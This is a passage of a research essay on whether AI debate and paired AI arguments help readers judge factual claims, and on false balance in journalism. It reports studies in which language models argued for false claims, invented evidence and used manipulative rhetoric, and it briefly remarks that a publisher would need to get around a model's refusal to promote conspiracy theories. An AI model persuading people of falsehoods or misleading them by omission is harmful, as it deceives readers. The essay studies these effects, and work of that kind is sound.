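The Wikipedia passages did about as well as paired arguments when ChatGPT was wrong and somewhat better when it was right, though neither difference was statistically significant. The passages also didn't require an AI to argue for a false claim. However, people spent about two and a half minutes on each claim with the passages, compared with one minute with ChatGPT's explanation.

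Newer experiments also favour showing people evidence, although the two described here did not include paired arguments. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on AI answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17% of participants' answers were correct. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a long document. They worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text, at comparable quality. AI explanations were also quick to use but led people to accept too many wrong answers.

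Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI verdict on each of eight claims and let them open the documents behind it. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people clicked on an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. A publisher that wants readers to see the evidence should therefore put the key passages on the page rather than behind a link.

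The tone of the single answer may matter too. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations designed to be persuasive did not improve people's decisions. About 30% of participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI, and the share was lower among those who also saw a persuasive explanation. This is another reason to doubt that an adviser built to win arguments is a fair substitute for one that states the evidence plainly.

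### When the adviser is wrong

The main attraction of debate is that it protects readers when a single adviser would be wrong, which average accuracy doesn't show. In the COVID-19 sessions, readers were about 14 points less accurate with a debate than with an adviser that was right, but about 33 points more accurate than with one that was wrong. Someone deciding whether to take a risky drug might reasonably prefer the debate even if the adviser is right 80% of the time.

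Readers don't know when the adviser is wrong, so they can't save debates for those occasions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten sets of decisions, including medical diagnoses and judgements about misinformation, and concluded that people are not good enough at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Advice can also make readers less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

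A debate is most valuable as insurance when somebody controls the AI adviser or has filled the web with material that it will cite. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false figure of more than a third of the population. Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false figure from a site in a network of fake news outlets that the Chinese government reportedly controls. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about such a petition in English, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. A reader who saw only the DeepSeek or Copilot answer would have benefited from an opposing AI that made this point.

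But an opposing AI can only supply information it has. de la Fuente and colleagues found that five of their six chatbots gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mismatched ballot signature. Two copies of any of those five would probably have argued from the same outdated law, and the one defending the correct deadline would have had the worse evidence. New propaganda poses a similar problem because a debater can't cite a fact-check that nobody has written yet. Debate also offers little protection against a dishonest operator, who can write the instructions for both sides.

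Readers can get some of the protection of a debate without holding one. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when asked to look at the evidence and sources again. Berger and colleagues tested a more formal method. A person and an AI each judge a question without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This method did better than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets. Because it needs a second person, it would suit a newsroom better than a reader at home, but someone reading alone could write down an answer before seeing the AI's and check the sources whenever the two disagree.

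## Does the true side win when both sides are argued by AI?

When AI argues both sides of a factual question equally well, the true side seems to have at most a modest advantage, and in several experiments it had none. Readers who start out with a false belief will on average keep it after seeing both arguments, unless the true one persuades them more than the false one.

In most experiments that measure the truth advantage, an AI argues only one side to each person. Applying their results to people who see both sides therefore requires an assumption about how the effects of opposing arguments combine.

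### Adding up two opposing cases

The simplest assumption is that each side's case shifts a reader's *log-odds* by a fixed amount and that the two shifts add. The log-odds of a belief held with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The same argument therefore changes the probability a lot for an unsure reader and very little for one who is nearly certain.

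As an invented example, suppose a reader gives a true claim a 30% chance of being true, which is a log-odds of −0.85. The argument for it adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and the argument against it subtracts 1.0.

| What the reader sees | Log-odds | Belief in the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neither case | −0.85 | 30% |
| True case only | 0.65 | 66% |
| False case only | −1.85 | 14% |
| Both cases | −0.35 | 41% |

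Showing both arguments reduces the benefit of the argument for the true side from 36 points to 11. It also prevents the 16-point loss that the argument for the false side would cause on its own. But a reader who sees both still thinks the claim is probably false.

The effect of the pair depends only on the difference in strength between the two cases, which is 0.5 here. If the false case also had a strength of 1.5, the reader would stay at 30%. If it had a strength of 2.0, the reader would fall to about 21% and would have been better off reading neither case.

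The COVID-19 sessions provide a rough check on this model. In log-odds, the single adviser shifted people's accuracy by about +1.2 when it was right and −1.0 when it was wrong. Adding both shifts to the debate readers' starting accuracy of 63% predicts that they would finish at 68%, and they finished at 70%. The calculation treats a group's accuracy as one person's belief, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the results suggest that the truth advantage in those debates was small, at about 0.2 or 0.3 in log-odds.

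*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment that suggests an even smaller advantage for the true side. Participants were paid for correct answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one.

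The false side seems to win that comparison because people who start at 70% have less room to rise than to fall. In log-odds, the shifts are almost equal, at +0.69 and −0.65, so showing people both cases would have left them at about 71% accuracy. The researchers repeated the test with another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions. By the same calculation, showing both cases in that test would have lowered accuracy from 75% to about 70%.

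### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the truth advantage on beliefs that matter more to people than quiz answers. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so the AI arguing against the theory nearly always had the true side.

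The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The fourth used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows how many points belief in the theory changed.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an accuracy rule | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
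| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy rule, the true side had no consistent advantage. Neither side did significantly better in either of the first two experiments, though participants in those experiments rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a conspiracy theory. Among the newer models, the true side did better with Gemini but worse with Claude and Grok.

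The true side did produce more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false case made many people slightly more willing to believe the theory, while the true case more often persuaded people to abandon it. The average change doesn't show this difference, which favours the true side.

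In a study by Costello and colleagues, after the AI had promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation that disclosed the deception and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its original level. People can therefore recover from a false case if the rebuttal comes immediately, though the study did not show anyone both cases as equals.

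A debate would give the true side less help than this correction did. The correction came last, nobody argued back, and participants learned that the first AI had misled them. Even so, their belief ended only 5.8 points below where it started, compared with 12.1 points for people who had heard only the case against their theory. Hearing the false case first seems to have roughly halved the benefit.

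### What could the false side say if it had to be accurate?

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it about as effective at arguing against them. If the two effects add, a reader who saw both cases would end up about 6 points less convinced of the theory. Paired arguments need this advantage for the true side to correct false beliefs, but the case against the theory lowered belief by 11 points when shown alone.

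The rule worked partly because GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was instructed to promote one. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. That 15% of conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the rule.

An AI arguing the false side could still persuade people without making false statements. It can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. For example, an AI defending hydroxychloroquine could truthfully say that the drug blocked the coronavirus in laboratory cells and that some small early studies looked promising, but not mention the large trials that found no benefit for hospital patients.

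An opponent could bring up those trials, which is a good reason to prefer a debate to a single adviser that misleads by omission. But after that, the false side can add little except the impression that its facts prove more than they do. A balanced answer could list the same facts and immediately explain why they don't settle the question.

Some models may not write the false side at all. When Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, even though it was allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points. This is arguably the right behaviour when a claim is settled, but a publisher would have to find a way around it to produce paired arguments with such a model.

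### Truth protects people who are confidently right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why some experiments find a truth advantage and others don't. The researchers asked people questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had an AI argue for an answer. Across 677 pooled conversations in which the AI disagreed with the person and its track record could not reveal whether it was right, it persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

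This gap depended on how confident people were beforehand. The table shows how often the researchers' statistical model predicts the AI would succeed.

| Confidence beforehand | AI argues for the truth | AI argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

The true side had almost no advantage among people who were unsure but a large one among people who were confident, mostly because those who were confidently right were hard to talk out of their answer. People who were confidently wrong were only slightly harder to correct than people who were unsure and wrong.

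So the truth advantage mainly protects correct beliefs, as debate did in the COVID-19 sessions. The true case also persuaded 77% of people who were confidently wrong, which is encouraging, but they heard nobody defend their original answer, as one side would in a debate. Confidence was also a poor guide to who needed correcting, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

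The true side had an advantage only when the AI gave reasons. When the AI claimed an answer was correct without explaining why, people were no more likely to accept the claim when it was true than when it was false. This favours debate, in which both sides have to give reasons.

People were much worse than AI at defending falsehoods. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% of the time with a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, and the gap between those two rates fell just short of statistical significance. The human gap was not significantly larger than GPT-5's, but the results fit a worrying possibility that the truth's advantage shrinks as the arguers improve.

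Older models sometimes conceded when they were assigned the false side. When GPT-4.5 had to argue, for example, that a sourdough starter that doubles every day and reaches full size on day 10 is half that size on day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. The correct answer is day 9. Across all the questions in the first three experiments, concessions were rare, and almost all came from an AI defending a falsehood. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. In a debate between current models, the false side probably won't give up the way GPT-3.5 sometimes did in the older fact-checking experiment.

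### Manipulative rhetoric

An accuracy rule also doesn't stop one side from presenting its case manipulatively. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this using detective stories with known culprits. Each of 369 participants read one AI debate in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The participants had not read the story, and the debaters were told not to invent facts.

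In most of the debates, one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric: anchoring (making early information weigh too heavily), logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points compared with a neutral debate (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The difference between a side using the rhetoric and its opponent using it was about twice as large.

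The estimates for the four kinds ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Each kind appeared in only about a fifth of the debates people read, so the experiment can't show which kinds matter most.

A shift of 8.6 points is about 0.35 in log-odds, slightly more than the truth advantage in the COVID-19 debates. If the two are comparable, a false side that used such rhetoric against a plain-spoken opponent could cancel out the truth advantage. But the 8.6-point estimate is probably too high for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it.

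Spotting the manipulation may help readers resist it. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only 30% of readers identified it. Readers were also asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Telling readers to look for physical evidence may be more promising. Readers who cited such evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons, although nobody in this experiment was told to look for it.

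The researchers considered showing ordinary users competing AI arguments and concluded that this would not necessarily make them less vulnerable to persuasion. Their results support this conclusion, because the readers were manipulated even though an opponent could reply.

### Who speaks first, and which side the model favours

Speaking order can also make a debate unequal, even when neither side is trying to manipulate anyone. In the detective debates, 63% of readers reached the right verdict when the true side spoke first, but only 41% did when it spoke second. Either way, about six in ten readers sided with whoever spoke first.

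This evidence for a first-speaker advantage is weaker than it looks. It comes from only four stories, and the order of speakers was the same in every version of each story. The two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

Experiments where AI decides the outcome differ on whether speaking first or second is an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an AI judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. *When Order Matters* (2026) found that speaking first was an advantage when AI agents debated in turn and settled on a majority answer. These groups were also more accurate when their strongest member went first.

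A publisher therefore can't correct for order by always letting the same side go first. Randomising the order would balance the effect across readers, but each reader would still see one side first. If both sides wrote each turn at the same time, neither would get an extra chance to reply, but one argument would still have to come first on the page.

The model may also argue better for the side it already agrees with, as all four models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did on moral and opinion questions.

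If this also holds for factual questions and human readers, a debate between two copies of a model will lean towards whatever that model would have said on its own. This will look like a truth advantage when the model is right, but it will favour the falsehood when the model is wrong, which is when readers most need a strong case against it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their AI results can't separate an advantage for the truth from an advantage for the model's own view. Their results with human persuaders offer some evidence that truth itself helps, because people arguing for the right answer did about as well if they had first got the question wrong (57%) as if they had got it right (55%).

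This kind of imbalance could be hard to detect. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own answer as clearer and more relevant, even though they won fewer debates. A publisher that used an AI to grade the quality of each side's arguments might conclude that the weaker side had the better case.

### Two arguers who are better than champions

Current AI systems argue very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn bonuses for changing people's minds. On average, they moved opinions by 8.3 points, which was 4.6 points less than the AI did.

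The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

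People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracies. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The experiment shows that readers can't be relied on to filter out false claims themselves, but it doesn't show that falsehood beats truth, because the questions were about policy.

When someone reads two such arguers, the extra skill on each side should largely cancel out, leaving the difference between the two cases to sway the reader. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, that difference may have little to do with which side is right. A side that can invent evidence will never run out of claims, while an honest opponent might. Two unrestricted arguers could also present more than 70 checkable claims in one sitting, far more than most people would check.

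A word limit would help equalise the number of claims, but it could also hurt the true side, because a false claim may take one sentence to make and several to refute. Answers of equal length can also differ in style. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers that varied in detail and confidence, and found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. A rule requiring accuracy would probably protect readers better than a word limit, but someone other than the reader would have to enforce it.

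## Does giving both sides equal space mislead people about settled questions?

Giving both sides equal space probably makes people overestimate how much experts disagree about settled questions. The effect is modest in the most careful experiments, and clearly stating which side the evidence supports can offset much of it. Most of this research is about journalism, where critics call the practice *false balance* because it makes two sides seem more evenly supported than they are. Nobody yet knows whether AI debate has the same effect, because the researchers who tested debates on people asked them whether a claim was true, not how much experts agree about it.

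### How journalists came to doubt balance

British and American newsrooms adopted balance as a professional norm in the first half of the twentieth century, according to the philosopher Giulia Terzian in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*. It made reporters look neutral. It was also practical, because a reporter on deadline who can't judge a scientific dispute can quote someone from each side and let readers decide.

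News coverage of climate change shows how equal space can mislead readers. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff examined articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Even if every quotation in such an article were accurate, readers would get a poor idea of what most climate scientists thought.

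The BBC recognised the problem early but took years to change its practice. In *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel* (2007), the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, recorded the BBC's view that the evidence no longer justified equal space for opponents of the climate consensus. In *Section 04 Impartiality* of its guidelines, updated in October 2010, the BBC asked programme makers to give views "due weight", which meant a minority view need not get as much room as the prevailing consensus.

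Even so, the geneticist Steve Jones still found false balance when he assessed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011). He thought most of the coverage was good, but he called its treatment of climate change a "microcosm of false balance", as Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage* recounts. Three years later Jones complained that BBC News was still making the same mistakes, according to Ponsford's *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management* (2014).

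In the summer of 2018, a local BBC station invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate a climate change denier on "Is climate change real?" Read refused and explained why in the Guardian. Tax Research UK's *A campaign win* (2018) reported that all BBC staff soon afterwards received a briefing note saying they did not need a "denier" to balance the debate. Under the BBC's current guidelines (*Section 2 Impartiality*), staff should avoid false equivalence.

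Giving each side due weight is harder for journalists than giving both sides equal space, because someone has to decide how much support each side has. That may be why the BBC found due weight easier to write into its guidelines than to practise.

### Do readers misjudge what experts think?

Boykoff and Boykoff studied what newspapers printed, which doesn't show what readers concluded from it. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues tested readers directly in several experiments on the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Koehler (2016) summarises these experiments in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* Some participants read a newspaper article that gave only the dominant expert view, that there is no link. Compared with them, participants who read a version that included claims of a link thought experts were less certain and disagreed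 more.

The participants in those experiments had no other information about what experts thought, so they had some reason to infer from the balanced article that experts were divided. Other early results were mixed. Koehler cites one experiment in which a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, and another in which opposing articles increased uncertainty about one issue but reduced it about a second.

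Koehler set a harder test by telling all participants how expert opinion truly split. In the experiment closest to public controversies, 393 Americans each saw one of four statements on which a panel of leading US economists had voted. The panel strongly supported two of the statements. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two statements, which were about robots and the minimum wage.

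All participants saw the percentages. Some also saw one short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and they knew that the researchers had picked one from each side. The comments therefore gave them no new information about how the panel had split. Yet they perceived less agreement on the two strongly supported statements than those who saw only the percentages, and about the same agreement on the other two. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the strongly supported statements to guide government policy.

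Koehler measured perceived agreement with three questions. The effect was clearest when people rated the general level of agreement (p of about 0.001). It was weaker when they estimated the chance that two randomly chosen experts would share an opinion (p = 0.033), and not statistically significant when they predicted how many of 20 further experts would agree (p = 0.107). People seem to have used the percentages when a question called for a number, while the comments influenced their overall impression.

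Three more experiments, with about 740 people after exclusions, used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had reviewed an unnamed film positively, neutrally or negatively, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Adding an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative lowered their estimates for acclaimed films by about 2 to 5 points. The effect was largest in the experiment that made people rate each extract, which suggests that paying close attention to the two sides strengthens the effect. This is a concern for AI debate, which depends on people reading the arguments closely.

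After ten films, those who had read opposing extracts also thought that the critics agreed much less in general, by about one standard deviation. Part of that gap may be because participants were accurately describing the extracts, which the researchers had chosen for their disagreement. But if some of it is a real change in how people see critics, a website that ran a debate on every claim could gradually lead its readers to believe that experts agree on very little.

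Koehler offers several explanations. People may forget to discount a comment that someone selected because it was unusual. Seeing two positions may draw them towards an even split between the two. Or the conflict itself may produce a general feeling of uncertainty. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, though each would need a different remedy.

### Can a statement of the evidence undo the damage?

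A *weight-of-evidence statement* tells readers how far the evidence or the experts favour one side. Koehler's percentages were a very precise statement of this kind, but they did not cancel the effect of the comments. Imundo and Rapp (2021) got a more hopeful result on climate change in *When Fairness Is Flawed*.

In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp showed people contrarian views such as "climate change is not a problem", either alone or next to arguments from climate scientists. In both cases, people then estimated less agreement among experts, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But people who then read a statement about the broad expert consensus showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific view.

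The obvious difference is timing, since the statement came last in these experiments and readers may give most weight to what they read last. Koehler randomly placed the percentages before or after the comments and found that order had no effect on perceived agreement. But this was a weak test, because everything was on one screen and people could look back at the percentages while they answered. A statement shown on its own after the arguments may still work better.

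Stating the consensus in a sentence could also help, because readers of a table have to work out for themselves what 93% implies for the dissenting comment next to it. Koehler cites an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which the numbers did more to protect people's beliefs about vaccines when the text came with a photograph of a scientist or a group of scientists.

The topics also differed. Most people have heard that climate scientists agree, so the statement reminded them of something they already partly knew. Rapp, in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, also described the statement as a reminder, which people accept and then apply. Few people know what economists think about surge pricing for taxis, so Koehler's participants had no such knowledge to recall.

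The main reason for the disagreement, however, is probably that the two studies define success differently. Koehler compared people who saw the percentages and the comments with people who saw only the percentages. Imundo and Rapp asked whether beliefs fell at all. An invented example shows how both results can be right:

| What the reader sees | Share of experts the reader thinks agree |
|---|---|
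| Nothing | 70% |
| Opposing views | 62% |
| Statement of the consensus | 90% |
| Opposing views and the statement | 83% |

The last row's 83% is higher than the first row's 70%, which suggests that the statement more than offset the effect of the opposing views. But it is seven points lower than the third row's figure, which suggests that the opposing views still had a harmful effect. The comparison with the third row is the relevant one for a publisher that could have printed the statement alone.

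Other research supports the use of such statements. In *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) tested 1,048 people and found that a consensus message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree, including when it appeared in a news article. Some researchers worried that conservatives would react against being told what scientists think. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments involving 19,200 participants and found no overall evidence that these messages backfire.

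### Rebuttals, warnings and extra speakers

A balanced article usually presents two claims side by side, but guests in a broadcast discussion can answer each other. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested whether such answers help. Across three experiments, 887 people, mostly German students, read about an invented disease for which health authorities recommended a vaccine. They then watched a mock television discussion in which someone questioned the vaccine's safety and the authorities' honesty.

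Watching the discussion weakened people's intention to get vaccinated in all three experiments. When a science advocate rebutted the claims, the damage was smaller. The researchers also changed two other features of the programme:

- **Extra speakers.** Five advocates faced one denier in some versions, and three faced three in others. The larger majority made no reliable difference, even when all the guests spoke.
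- **A warning.** Some people first read a short explanation of false balance, which left open whether the coming discussion suffered from it. It protected their intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments that used it, and their general attitude to the vaccine in only one of them.

The warning about false balance had a small effect. Rebuttal accounted for between two and seven times as much of the variation in people's intentions and confidence as the warning did. The warning helped about equally with and without a rebuttal, so a publisher could use both. However, it might also lead readers to dismiss the weaker-looking side of a dispute that really is open, which Schmid and colleagues did not test.

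The result for extra speakers counts against trying to improve AI debate by having several AIs argue for the true side against a single opponent. Readers don't seem to treat the number of speakers as a measure of the evidence. The result on rebuttal is more encouraging, but the students had an easier contest to judge than an AI debate would give them. The denier delivered the same two messages whether or not anyone rebutted them, so the students never saw a reply to the rebuttal, which the false side in an AI debate could give.

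### Hearing a false claim again

Giving both sides equal space could also do harm more slowly, because claims tend to feel truer to people who have seen them before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to understand, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested the effect on people who had good reason to resist it. Participants who accepted climate science (47 in one experiment and 110 in another) saw a series of claims for eight seconds each. Fifteen minutes later they rated those claims and some new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Their average ratings were:

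| Claims | New | Seen once before |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' claims, first experiment | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| Sceptics' claims, first experiment | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Scientists' claims, second experiment | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Sceptics' claims, second experiment | 3.18 | 3.78 |

In the second experiment, seeing the sceptics' claims once before raised their ratings from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. The average rating also rose among the people most alarmed about climate change, from 2.97 to 3.50. In the first experiment, however, half of the sceptics' claims were accurate, so its results concern unwelcome claims more than false ones.

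Repetition helped the scientists' claims at least as much. So if both sides' claims appear equally often in a debate, the gap between them should stay about the same. The danger is greater for readers who would not otherwise have seen the false claim, and for those who later see it without a reply. The same false claim may also appear many times in an AI debate of several turns, since an opponent usually has to repeat a claim to answer it.

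The experiments did not include rebuttals, so they can't show whether repeating a claim still makes it feel truer when a good rebuttal immediately follows it. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which warning people that some statements were false weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

### Is it reasonable to infer doubt from a disagreement?

One might blame readers for drawing the wrong conclusion from a balanced report, since nothing stops them from looking up the evidence. Terzian argues that their conclusion is often reasonable and that the publisher is mostly at fault. The argument runs roughly as follows:

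1. A reputable news outlet presents two people who disagree about a factual claim.
2. By giving both a platform, the outlet gives its audience a reason to think that both are credible and that the dispute is a serious one.
3. When credible people seriously disagree about a fact, the likeliest explanation is that the evidence does not settle it.
4. Most of the audience cannot assess the evidence themselves, and the outlet may be one of their best sources on what experts think.
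5. It is therefore reasonable for them to conclude that the question is open.
6. If the claim is settled, this conclusion is false, and the outlet could have foreseen that people would draw it.

The second premise rests partly on how people interpret each other in conversation. Two contradictory statements can't both be true, so when an outlet reports both, an audience that trusts it will naturally guess that both deserve consideration. The editor might instead have wanted to expose the weaker speaker, but listeners who don't already know the subject can't tell whether that was the reason.

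Philosophers call this kind of evidence *higher-order evidence* because it is about how good other evidence is. Terzian thinks a publisher can't easily withdraw it. A broadcaster that invites a guest and then tells the audience to ignore them contradicts itself and may lose some of the trust that made it useful. The experiments by Imundo and Rapp suggest that, on climate change, correction is easier than Terzian thinks, but they tested short texts, not a famous broadcaster disowning its own guest.

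The best argument for balance is that experts and editors are sometimes wrong. *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel* argued that it was not the BBC's job to close down the climate debate, and warned of "bias by elimination". A publisher that leaves out a view may also look biased to the people who hold it, and they can easily find that view elsewhere without a reply. Despite the evidence that balance can do harm, Koehler allows that it may matter more than ever now that people can choose news that suits them. Schipani, in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, adds that the public tends to trust scientists only when they agree. If so, hiding real disagreement would reinforce a false picture of science and leave people unprepared for changes in expert advice, like those during the COVID-19 pandemic.

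These are good reasons to report dissent, but they justify giving it equal space only when it has roughly equal support. Schmid and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to the weight an unscientific view receives, not to its presence. A newspaper can limit that weight by giving dissent one paragraph out of twenty, but AI debate has less room to do so because equal turns are part of what makes it look fair.

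### How an AI debate differs from a balanced news report

Terzian's second premise is much weaker when an AI writes the arguments. When a broadcaster finds an expert who doubts a claim, the audience learns that such an expert exists, but an AI will argue against almost any claim if told to. A reader who understands this should learn nothing about the evidence from seeing two opposing cases. The publisher can also say afterwards that one side was wrong without contradicting itself, much as a law school can hold a mock trial without endorsing both sides.

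Readers may not reason this way, however. Koehler's participants knew exactly how the researchers had chosen the comments and were influenced anyway. Imundo and Rapp's participants took little notice of whether the contrarian was an expert, so they might not discount an AI either. Hosting a debate on whether vaccines cause autism can also suggest that the answer is in doubt, unless the site treats every claim the same way. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, attached AI-written opposing views to opinion articles, where people expect disagreement.

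Rebuttal is the other large difference, and it could make equal space either less or more misleading. It may show readers that the false side has no good answer to the main evidence, which two isolated assertions can't do. But an exchange can also be more vivid than a sentence or two from each side. Koehler expected that a video of two experts debating might distort perceptions more than written comments did, though none of the experiments tested this.

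Paired arguments would also bring back false balance, which current chatbots mostly avoid on settled science. In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), researchers asked chatbots about conspiracy theories. Most answered with facts, but two versions of one chatbot made the theories seem somewhat credible by presenting both sides. A later test, *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), found that three open models did not shift towards false balance when users expressed doubts about climate change, vaccines or evolution. A publisher that replaced such answers with paired arguments would be adding false balance on purpose, and would need a benefit that justified it.

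The accuracy gains from AI debate, of about seven to ten points, are compatible with the journalism research, because the debate studies measured whether people judged claims correctly and the journalism studies measured how much they thought experts agreed. Suppose 60 of 100 readers are right about a settled claim, and the group's average estimate is that 80% of experts agree on it. After a debate, 68 readers are right, but the average estimate of expert agreement has fallen to 70%. A debate researcher would correctly report a success, and a journalism researcher would correctly report harm.

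The lower estimate of agreement could still harm readers later, when they meet another claim on the subject. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes an experiment with 755 people in which misinformation lowered both perceived consensus and belief in human-caused climate change. The researchers' statistical model suggests that the loss of perceived consensus contributed to the loss of belief, though this kind of model can't prove it.

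A weight-of-evidence statement after the debate is the most promising safeguard, but a publisher that knows enough to write one could simply give readers the answer, with reasons. The debate would then be worth adding only if it explained the answer better or reached people who would reject it from a single source. If the publisher leaves the statement to an AI, the statement will be wrong whenever that AI is wrong, which is when readers most need the debate.

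### An experiment that could decide the question

A single experiment could measure both outcomes. Researchers would choose some settled claims and some open ones, using surveys that have established how far experts agree on each, and recruit a representative sample of the public. They would randomly assign each person to read nothing about a claim, or to read a single AI answer that states the evidence, paired arguments without replies, or a full AI debate. Half of each group would then read a weight-of-evidence statement. With about 400 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

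Everyone would judge the claim, state their confidence, estimate how many of 100 experts agree with it, and rate the general level of expert agreement. Koehler's results suggest that people's estimates of the number can be inconsistent with their ratings of general agreement. A few weeks later, the same people would judge the original claim again and a new one on the same subject.

The open claims are essential because, without them, a format that made people think experts agree about everything would look perfect. A good format should raise perceived agreement on settled claims and leave it low on open ones.

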